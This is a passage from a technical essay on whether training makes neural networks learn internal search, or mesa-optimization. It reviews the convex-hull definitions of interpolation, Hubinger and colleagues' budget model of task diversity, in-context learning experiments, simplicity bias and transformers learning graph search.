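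### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another way to sort new situations is by whether a system can handle them through interpolation, which means filling in between examples it has seen. It is hard to make precise the claim that networks handle new inputs well only when they interpolate and that anything further out requires search, though the claim sounds reasonable.

The standard definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. If the examples are pins on a board, their hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A system interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

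In high dimensions almost everything falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a known theorem about $N$ points drawn evenly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that one more point lands inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if $N$ is smaller than that. For $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small image has several hundred dimensions, one for each pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, only 0.6% of the volume is deeper than a twentieth of the radius, so new points nearly always land far out, where the hull doesn't reach. *On the expected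 number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other distributions also require exponentially many samples.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether the structure in real images makes this easier. They used a million photographs from ImageNet for training and 100,000 for testing, and measured hulls in the features computed by a trained network, which describes each photograph with 512 numbers. When they kept ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With twenty numbers it was 26%, and with thirty it was 1%. Artificial data that lay along a single curve winding through many dimensions also required exponentially many examples.

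Image classifiers do well on test photographs anyway. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a system interpolates or extrapolates, in this sense, doesn't indicate how well it generalizes. It also doesn't indicate whether the system needs search, since a classifier answers without looking for a plan.

The house-price example shows that the definition has little to do with difficulty. Suppose each of the ten features is either yes or no. The 1,024 possible combinations are the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others. A learner that has seen 1,023 of them must therefore extrapolate to the last one, but it will get the price exactly right if the features contribute separately. Being inside the hull also doesn't make a problem easy. Seven lies between six and eight, but a learner that has seen only that six and eight are even would be wrong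 to conclude that seven is even.

By the usual definition, a network almost never interpolates, so its success can't be dismissed as "mere interpolation". For the same reason, the fact that a system works outside its training data isn't enough to infer that it searches. It is more useful to ask which regularities connect the new case to the old ones, and whether the system has learned them.

### Pressure from the world

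Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on Wentworth's essay that the world itself selects for agents that can handle situations they couldn't have memorized. This argument doesn't depend on training favoring compact programs. Ruthenis added that developers already do something similar when they train models without repeating examples.

But never repeating an example guarantees only that the inputs are new. Many of them will be new combinations of familiar parts, which a model can handle with rules like the ones in Book B. Ruthenis's stronger version, in which agents have to thrive in whole environments they have never encountered, is more likely to involve new parts and changed rules. Stored heuristics are much less likely to be enough there, though an agent also has to learn how the new environment works before it can plan well in it.

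Ruthenis's condition that agents couldn't have memorized "even near-correct responses" is also harder to meet than it looks. An animal in an unfamiliar valley has no memorized response to the valley as a whole, but it may still have good responses to steep ground, running water and the smell of a predator. Following all of them at once may be enough to keep it alive. Because this kind of selection rewards whatever works, it favors search only if the animal regularly faces problems there that its combined responses get wrong.

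## How task diversity shifts work from training to runtime

The work of finding a good answer can happen during training or at runtime. In amortized optimization, training does most of the work and produces a learned function that needs little computation to give an answer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more varied a system's tasks are, the greater the advantage of doing the work at runtime instead, and they support this with a short formula they call a toy model. Other researchers have since trained networks on increasing numbers of tasks and observed which methods the networks switched to.

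### The budget model

The model measures work in bits of optimization power, where one bit cuts a set of options in half. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because 1,024 halves down to 1 in ten steps. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper, someone asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. Another reader suggested comparing the set of all parameter settings with the set that does at least as well as the trained network:

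$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{size of the whole set}}{\text{size of the set that does at least as well}}.$$

The same reader admitted that these sizes aren't properly defined when parameters can take any value. Bits are therefore a way to reason about training, but nobody can measure them in a real training run.

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network's policy, or the trained network can supply them itself by choosing among actions. The model has four quantities:

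- $N$ is the number of different instances of the task, each of which needs "a completely distinct policy".
- $P$ is the total optimization power that training applies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained network applies at runtime, in whichever instance it faces.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training has to spend to produce a network capable of $x$.

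After paying for the network's ability to optimize, training has $P - f(x)$ left for tuning. It has to spread this over all $N$ instances, so each gets $(P - f(x))/N$. The network doesn't have to share out its runtime work, because it does that work afresh each time. If training picks the $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization in total, the result is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

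where $f(x)$ can't exceed $P$. Raising $x$ by one bit helps in every instance, while one bit of tuning helps in only one. So it pays to keep raising $x$ until the next bit would cost $N$ bits of training.

The paper gives no numbers, so this illustration assumes $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. The next bit then adds about $20x$ to $f(x)$, so $x^*$ equals $N/20$ until $f(x)$ reaches $P$ at $x = \sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6 bits.

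| Instances ($N$) | Runtime bits ($x^*$) | Tuning bits per instance | Total per instance | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 5 |

Building an internal optimizer has little benefit when there are only 20 instances. With 2,000, all of the training effort goes into building one, and each instance gets six times as much optimization as it would from tuning alone.

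According to a footnote in the paper, the network's own computing power also limits $x$. If a forward pass could do only 5 bits of optimization, then in the last row training would put 250 bits into the optimizer and the rest into tuning, for a total of about 9.9 bits per instance.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Now suppose the 2,000 instances need only 20 distinct policies, each shared by 100 instances. Tuning a policy then helps 100 instances, so the right value of $N$ is 20. The best amount of runtime optimization falls back to 1 bit, and each instance gets 500.5 bits instead of 31.6, even though the number of different instances hasn't changed. Levesque's adding task is an extreme case, since the carrying rule is a single policy that covers every list.

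So applying the model requires counting distinct policies, but the usual arguments about rich worlds are based on the number of distinct situations. Even when there are few policies, the network has to recognize which one to use for each instance, and the model leaves out the resources this takes.

One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised this objection using language models. Developers first train such a model on a broad range of text and then adapt it to particular jobs, and the more jobs they have in mind, the more useful the broad training is. The commenter thought the formula failed here because the jobs don't need separate policies. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many of them just by predicting text. But predicting text could count as one policy and still require a lot of work at runtime, so GPT-2 doesn't settle whether the formula is right.

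The other contested assumption is that $f(x)$ barely depends on the environment. Hubinger and colleagues justified it by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Rohin Shah objected that this is false of any optimizer that works in practice, humans included. To avoid repeating what training has already worked out, an optimizer must have that knowledge built in, and the knowledge differs between environments. He pointed out that many NP-hard problems become easy when they have a particular structure. For example, fast methods exist for 2-SAT, the version of 3-SAT in which each condition involves only two variables. But a solver benefits from that structure only if it is designed to use it.

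Hubinger replied that the difficulty of building an optimizer does vary between environments, but that he expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need. He agreed to soften the footnote, which now calls the difficulty "relatively independent" of the environment. Shah answered that his intuition was strongly the opposite, and the exchange ended there.

Their disagreement matters a great deal for the result. If the cost of an optimizer matches the earlier illustration at $N = 20$ but grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that $f(x) = \tfrac{N}{2}x^2$, then $x^*$ stays at 1 bit for every $N$, and diversity no longer shifts any work to runtime. If the cost instead grows with the square root of $N$ from the same starting point, $x^*$ still rises, but only to 3.2 bits at 200 instances and 10 bits at 2,000. The argument therefore depends on optimizers carrying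 over well between environments. Wentworth's problem relaxation would help if it works as broadly as he thinks.

Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution. They argue that plant behavior, which evolution shaped directly, had to stay very simple because evolution's optimization was spread over a huge range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves, using what they sense at the time, and they behave in much more complex ways. Humans have taken this furthest and do well even in entirely new surroundings.

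The comparison fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it. Plants differ from animals in many other ways, such as having no muscles, so complex behavior might do them little good. A nervous system also lets an animal react quickly and form habits, neither of which requires comparing plans.

Shah objected to the formula but expected much the same outcome. According to a summary of his views by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he thought that if current techniques led to human-level AI within two decades, the AI was about 70% likely to be a mesa-optimizer. He expected developers to train it on a huge variety of tasks, and he thought gradient descent was too simple and inefficient to produce sophisticated learning except by creating a system that learns for itself.

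### Networks trained on more and more tasks

Researchers can test part of this argument by studying in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. They train a model, usually a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), on a fixed set of tasks, then test it on tasks outside the set. If it has only memorized the training tasks, it should fail.

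*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) used tasks simple enough that the best possible answers could be calculated. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The network is given up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers $\mathbf{x}$ and an output $y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ plus random noise, and has to predict the output for the next input. The number of different $\mathbf{w}$'s in training ranged from a handful to about a million.

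They compared the network with two ideal procedures. The first knows only the training tasks. It checks how well each stored $\mathbf{w}$ fits the examples and averages them, giving far more weight to those that fit well. No procedure can do better on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which estimates $\mathbf{w}$ directly from the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

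Here $X$ holds the example inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ their outputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression stores no tasks, and it is the best possible procedure for new tasks.

The difference is easy to see with one number in place of eight. Suppose an input of 1 gave 2.1 and an input of 2 gave 3.9, so the hidden slope is probably near 2. With the noise variance of 0.25 that the experiment used, ridge regression estimates

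$$\frac{1 \times 2.1 + 2 \times 3.9}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} \approx 1.89.$$

A procedure that stored only the slopes 1 and 5 would give almost all the weight to 1, because 5 fits the examples much worse. For an input of 3, it would predict about 3, while ridge regression predicts 5.7.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did as well as the first procedure on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the network on more data from the same tasks. The extra data moved it back toward the stored tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when the number was above it, even though relying on the stored tasks would have given a lower training error. At 32,768 tasks, the network matched ridge regression on new tasks halfway between two training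 tasks.

The threshold only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the lists, from about 16,000 tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 33,000 for lists of 16 and 66,000 for lists of 32. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with list length, so a network that had to cover them with stored examples would soon have needed far more of them in training. This is good evidence for step 3 of the argument in a case where the researchers could measure it.

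In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar switch with images. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random matrix and shuffled the labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. The network saw a series of scrambled pictures with their labels and had to label the next one.

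With few training tasks, the network memorized them and got no better as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it learned to use the examples to identify which training task it was in, which didn't help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, it learned from the examples even when the task was new. After 99 examples, it correctly labeled 74% of digits and 62% of the clothing pictures in Fashion MNIST, although it had trained only on digits. It correctly labeled only 19% of small color photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

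For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues also trained a plain network that received one picture at a time, with no examples to learn from. The number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size, and it never generalized to new tasks. Among networks that did receive examples, memory available at runtime predicted performance better than parameter count did. Both results fit the idea that these networks learned tasks at runtime instead of storing them in their parameters.

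Their results on training speed fit the 2019 model less well. Training often stalled for tens of thousands of steps before the general method appeared, and the stall got longer as the number of tasks increased. Some networks trained on very many tasks were still stuck when training ended. Here $f(x)$ seems to depend on the environment after all. However, larger training batches shortened the stall, and giving one task a larger share of the training data removed it. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that diversity can speed training up. Its tasks share structure, which the network learns first, and it then learns the differences between tasks much faster. Whether diversity makes a general method harder to find seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common.

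### When stored answers come back

A network may learn the general rule and later lose it. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression, classification, and guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn from a series of draws. On all three kinds of task, the networks behaved either like a memorizing rule, which assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, or like a general rule, which doesn't. With a middling number of training tasks, the networks started close to the general rule and moved toward the memorizing one as training went on.

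Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After $t$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the odds in favor of the memorizing rule are

$$\log \frac{p(\text{memorizing})}{p(\text{general})} = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better the memorizing rule predicts the training data than the general rule does, and the last term is a penalty for the memorizing rule's extra complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network relies more on the general rule. The first term grows with $t$ and eventually overtakes the penalty, and the network then switches to the memorizing rule. Adding tasks makes the memorizing rule more complex, and the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

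The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the formula then closely matched the networks' predictions, including in conditions they hadn't used for fitting. On regression it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The complexity term is cruder, since it comes from running ordinary file compressors on code and data for each rule. Wider networks also memorized more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller in larger networks.

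Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain used ten symbols and had its own table of probabilities. A two-layer transformer trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them. With more than that, it suddenly developed a general method, but if there were fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, it would go back to memorizing if training continued long enough.

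The lower threshold depends on how quickly a general circuit forms relative to a memorizing one in the same network. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the general circuit, the threshold doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold appears to be set by how many chains the network can store. It is less certain because they estimated it from how the delay before memorization lengthened as they added chains.

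Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived when each rule should appear. In their setting, a document is a series of words drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, and each topic has its own frequencies for a vocabulary of $K$ words. The best rule for an unfamiliar topic is to count. If a word has appeared $c$ times among the first $t$ words, the chance that it comes next is

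$$\frac{c + 1}{t + K}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, the rule gives a word that appeared 9 times in the first 128 a 10/160 chance of coming next, or about 6%. The amount of training a network needs to learn this rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more training words than the roughly $D \times K$ numbers the network must store. With many topics, the network therefore learns the counting rule first and uses it for longer. Both predictions matched the behavior of small transformers without any fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network must eventually stop using the general rule as training data grows, unless something limits its parameters or its training.

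This seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues, who found that above their threshold extra training only strengthened the general rule. They trained some of their smaller networks four times as long and saw no reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, report a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks. The results are compatible if a general rule lasts as long as the network is too small to store its tasks or training stops early enough. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also describes error on new tasks rising as training continues when there are few tasks, and falling steadily when there are many. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), more varied tasks narrow the performance gap between old and new tasks, but one of the two learners it studies becomes less accurate on the old ones.

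The 2019 formula doesn't predict that longer training can make a general rule disappear. In the illustration with 200 instances, doubling the training budget adds tuning but leaves $x^*$ at 10 bits. In these experiments, however, longer training on the same tasks replaced work at runtime with stored knowledge. So diversity has to be large relative to the size of the network and the length of its training, and a fixed set of tasks that seems diverse enough at first can stop being so as training continues. Nobody knows how to make this comparison for large language models because, as Raventós and colleagues note, it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

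### What the general rules do

The experiments support the claim that diversity replaces memorized tasks with a rule that also works on new ones. But none of the rules identified so far is search in the narrow sense. Ridge regression solves a set of equations, much as Gauss-Jordan elimination does. The formula computes the $\mathbf{w}$ that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large numbers, without trying any other $\mathbf{w}$. The rule for documents adds one to a count. In the Markov chains, the general circuit, called an induction head, finds earlier places where the current symbol occurred and averages the symbols that followed. It does not compare plans.

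In the regression experiment, the memorizing procedure is the one that looks more like search. As defined mathematically, it treats every stored task as a candidate, scores each against the examples and favors the best. Greater task diversity moved the network from this procedure toward a formula that uses no candidates. But the networks may not literally compute either procedure. When Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuit for Markov chains, they found that it averages information from the whole sequence into one summary of which chain probably produced it. When they replaced this summary with one from a different chain, the network made predictions for that chain. The circuit worked more like a switch between stored tables than a procedure that tests them one by one.

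These rules are search only in the broad sense, if at all, since they return predictions instead of plans. Each one also covers only a narrow class of problems. For example, a network that can do every eight-number regression has learned nothing about Markov chains. Kirsch and colleagues' network learned a more general method, which carries over from images of digits to images of clothes, but their tests measured its accuracy without identifying the algorithm.

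All of this work used tasks on which a network can do well without comparing plans, and for several of them a short calculation gives the best possible answer. For example, learning search could not have improved a network trained on many regressions, because ridge regression was already optimal. None of these tasks is like the one-player hash game, where search clearly helps. To test whether diversity produces search where it would help, researchers would have to vary the number of training tasks in a setting such as mazes or logic puzzles, then examine how the networks that succeed on new tasks reach their answers.

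## Whether training favors search because it is compact

Even on a task where search would clearly help, a network will search only if training produces a search procedure (step 6 of the argument). People usually expect training to do this because search is compact. *Searching for Search* compares a book of good chess openings with a much shorter program that looks ahead through the consequences of each move and might arrive at the same recommendations. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer a highly compressed version of its own policy, since training has to encode only how to look for good actions. They think training methods generally favor simpler algorithms. If this bias were strong enough, training on a single long maze could produce a program that solves every maze.

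Wentworth explains why training would favor compactness. If a policy depends on only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take any value without changing what the network does. A simple policy depends on fewer parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find it. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters with 256 possible values each. A policy that fixes 100 of them leaves $256^{900}$ settings for the rest, and a policy that fixes 110 leaves $256^{890}$. The simpler policy has $256^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as many settings. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* makes the same argument about computer programs of a fixed length, exponentially more of which carry out a simple rule than a complicated one.

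Wentworth also thinks that recursion makes a reusable search routine especially compact, because one retargetable routine can handle every subproblem, while hard-wiring would require a separate routine for each.

### The cost of running a search

Vendrov's main objection is that you can't tell from a program's length how long it will take to run. For example, a program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Vendrov thinks this is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A program that tries every route through a maze is also short but slow.

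Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size, which Vendrov describes as at most 50 sequential steps with up to 100 million multiplications in each. A shorter program would not reduce the network's number of parameters, and any compute used to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct policy. Vendrov thinks the best use of this fixed amount of compute may well be a large collection of heuristics.

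Hubinger and colleagues partly agreed. They expected a penalty on description length to favor mesa-optimizers, and a penalty on running time to disfavor them because training could work out useful heuristics in advance. They also speculatively conjectured that a Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates) can't be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the fewest layers of gates.

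The claim about layers is easy to believe. If gates can take any number of inputs, three layers are enough to store a complete table of answers, so a limit on layers alone favors lookup. The claim about gates is less convincing, because the smallest known circuit for the one-player hash game hashes several sequences of letters and outputs one that wins.

### What training treats as simple

Deep networks can fit almost any function to their training data, so some built-in bias must determine which one they learn. A commentary from the University of Oxford describes this bias as a kind of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, but adds that "there are many versions of the razor".

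In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov and another researcher, Lucius Bushnaq, debated which version applies. Vendrov credited weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes the sum of the squared parameters, $\sum_i w_i^2$. But a network with a lower sum can need a longer description. If one parameter is 10 and all the others are zero, the network is quick to describe and the sum is 100. If 25 parameters are each 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, the description has to list every sign, but the sum is 25.

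Vendrov also doubted the argument from parameter space. If most of the parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were free to vary, he would expect developers to be able to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100 without hurting performance. In practice, he wrote, they could only roughly halve the size of such models before performance dropped dramatically. Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in parameter space are free, the region is already very large. He also suspected that free directions don't always correspond to removable parameters. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of two parameters, many pairs give the same output, but setting either to zero ruins it.

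Bushnaq then described a mathematical link between the two kinds of simplicity. The region of good settings around a trained network is broader when the network computes fewer independent features of its input. He suggested that weight decay discourages the parts of a network from passing much information to each other, which should lead to fewer features. He considered this a measure of complexity but wasn't sure that it matched description length. Vendrov said that if the two put roughly equal pressure on training, it would be "definitely a crux" for him.

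He had already conceded other parts of Wentworth's case. He accepted that general methods of producing heuristics, such as problem relaxation, are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, unlike standard transformers.

Interest in the breadth of these regions as a measure of generalization has since mostly faded, according to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, worked with volume directly instead. He measures the complexity of a trained network as

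$$C = -\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of settings with nearly the same outputs}}{\text{volume of all settings}}.$$

He considered an ideal learner that starts with all settings equally likely and updates on the data by Bayes' rule. He proved that its total prediction error is at most $C$ bits above that network's, plus a small tolerance for each example. The bound holds even if later inputs come from a different source than earlier ones.

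This would support the compactness argument if every short program corresponded to a network with low $C$. Bushnaq thinks that is probably false for arbitrary architectures, and he found the claim harder than expected to prove even for transformers that write out a chain of thought. His result also concerns an ideal learner, which gradient descent may only approximate. He compares networks with programs that have limited time and memory, which excludes any search that takes too long to run, so the careful version of the argument already includes Vendrov's point about how much computation search needs.

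Copying a number shows how much the two kinds of simplicity can differ. "Return the input unchanged" is about as short as a program gets. But suppose a plain network, in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next, is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones. It won't reliably copy even ones. The network has no way to store one copying rule and apply it to every digit, so it has to learn to copy each digit separately. Because the last digit of an odd binary number is always 1, nothing in training connects the last output to the last input.

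Human brains may be under more pressure to be compact than trained networks are. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. The human genome is far too small to list each of the brain's connections. So compactness might help explain why people like Benito can search, but that wouldn't imply that a trained network will.

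### What one forward pass can compute

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought inside TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same number of layers however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, such a transformer can't tell whether a route exists between two points on an arbitrarily large map of one-way streets.

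A chain of thought removes this limit if it is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, determined how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps, where $n$ is the length of the input:

| Steps written out | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more, but still not routes on one-way maps |
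| About $n$ | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a route exists on a one-way map |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Even the last row doesn't leave enough time to try every candidate when the number of candidates grows exponentially.

These limits apply to inputs of unlimited size, but real inputs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 32 layers are enough to decide which points are connected in any graph (a set of points with links between some of them) of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the number in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the limit is 2.1 billion points. These figures imply that doubling the number of points takes only two more layers. The network can do this by joining paths. If it has worked out that B is four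 steps from A and that C is four steps from B, it can conclude that C is within eight steps of A.

A fixed number of layers therefore rules out a long sequential search, but a network can explore many paths in parallel. This answers part of Vendrov's objection. Parallel search works well for graphs because every vertex appears in the input, which gives the network a place to store its results for each one. A chess position doesn't come with a list of the positions that could follow it, so a network would have to construct those as well.

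### Training networks to search graphs

Proofs of this kind show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether training does so in small transformers. Each problem listed the arrows of a graph with no cycles, a starting vertex, and a goal. The network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. A problem's difficulty depended on its lookahead, the number of steps ahead the network had to look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

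In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually only one or two. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such graphs, with up to 41 vertices, did badly on problems with a longer lookahead, even at lengths that had occasionally appeared in training. The researchers then built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. The same kind of network trained on this set was nearly perfect on unseen graphs.

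To find out how the network worked, the researchers altered its attention weights, which control how much each part of the input draws on the others, and traced which changes affected the answer. On almost all the problems they examined, the network kept a set of reachable vertices for each vertex in the graph and expanded these sets by joining paths. If vertex 3 was in vertex 1's set and vertex 5 was in vertex 3's set, the next layer could add vertex 5 to vertex 1's set.

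This is good evidence that training can produce a general method for solving search problems. The method is also retargetable, since the goal is part of the input. It is a borderline case of search in the narrow sense, because the network checks what every vertex leads to but never lists and compares complete routes.

The network also didn't learn the method in its most general form. If the distance doubled in each of six layers, it could look 64 steps ahead. But a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could handle at most 14. It often joined smaller sets than it could have, and training didn't correct this because smaller sets were enough for the training problems. The shortest program would use the same rule in every layer, but a transformer learns each layer's parameters separately. As *Searching for Search* points out, a transformer that uses a subroutine several times has to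 learn it several times, which removes much of the saving Wentworth expected from reusable routines.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of 31 vertices, larger networks didn't consistently need less training. They also let networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. Three layers were then enough for every graph size tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't reduce the total compute required.

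Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for this kind of written-out search, and that gradient-based training can find it if the training examples are suitable. A network with $k \geq 3$ layers can also look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before it chooses a branch, so a ten-layer network can look 129 steps ahead.

Training is less successful without easy examples to start from. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from the center. The network has to pick the branch that ends at the goal, and nothing near the center shows which one that is. They trained each network on branches of a single length and gave it only the right answer, with no credit for partial progress. A small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead in a single forward pass.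 Fine-tuned versions of much larger language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in its prompt, reached seven.

Language models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, so the models had enough layers for the longer problems. Models trained to write out the steps learned within 20 training updates to solve graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues think Saparov's networks did much better in a single pass because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones, which let them extend a short search into a longer one.

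Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, so it can miss a good algorithm if partly built versions of it don't improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues raised this concern about search in 2019, when they suggested that much of a search procedure might have to be in place before performance improved at all. If so, training could fail to find a search procedure even if it were compact and took little compute to run.

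Hard training problems can even lead a network away from a general method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that can tell which vertices are connected as long as the shortest path between any connected pair has at most $3^L$ steps, where $L$ is the number of layers (nine steps for two layers). They proved that training examples within this limit push the network toward the general method, while examples beyond it push the network toward a heuristic based on how many links each vertex has. When they removed the examples beyond the limit, standard transformers also learned the general method. So a richer set of problems favors a general method only if the network is deep enough to solve most of the problems that way.

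### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it answers. Each extra loop adds sequential steps without adding parameters, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains, so the network can learn a subroutine once and reuse it. Looped transformers are recurrent, and Vendrov granted that recursion would favor search in recurrent networks.

Looped networks do seem to learn reusable steps. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped transformers had to combine a chain of facts, and more loops in training generally let them learn longer chains. One network needed most of its training to handle chains of up to four facts, then very few additional updates to reach 19. Finding the rule was apparently harder than applying it more times. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) measured a recurrent network trained on 9-by-9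 mazes. Its answers settled after about 6 loops on average for mazes of that size and about 20 for 33-by-33 mazes, although this doesn't show whether the network compared routes.

A rule that works for a few loops may fail after many. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified network with three loops on chains of four vertices, where it had to say which vertices were connected. With six loops it was perfectly accurate on chains of 16, but with too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it reported connections that didn't exist. After $t$ loops, the network's internal state is

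$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}\,(P^{3^t} - E).$$

Here $P$ represents the links in the graph, and raising it to the power $3^t$ means that each loop triples the distance the network covers. $E$ treats every pair of vertices alike, and $\gamma$ is a learned number. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, extra loops do no harm. But three loops leave some connections unresolved in the training graphs, and training compensates by making $\gamma$ slightly smaller than 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, for example, the factor in front of the information about the graph is 0.88 after three loops, 0.026 after six and 0.00002 after seven, so the network soon loses the information about which vertices are connected.

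The exact rule, with $\gamma = 1$, is at least as simple as the one the network learned, and it works for any number of loops. The network learned a slightly different value because it fit the training problems better at three loops. A preference for compact rules therefore won't reliably outweigh even a small gain in training performance.

Compactness is still a good reason to expect general, reusable parts in trained networks. Saparov's networks, for example, learned a way of joining paths instead of storing a route for every pair of vertices. Compactness is a weaker reason to expect search, because the carrying rule for addition and the formula for ridge regression are also compact, and they give the answer without trying candidates. Where no such direct method exists, training is likely to favor search only if the architecture can run it with little computation and learning to solve easier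 problems moves the network toward it. Chess has many easy problems, such as checkmates in one move, but a standard transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass has to construct and evaluate every future position it considers within a fixed number of layers.

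## Whether search by itself copes with new problems

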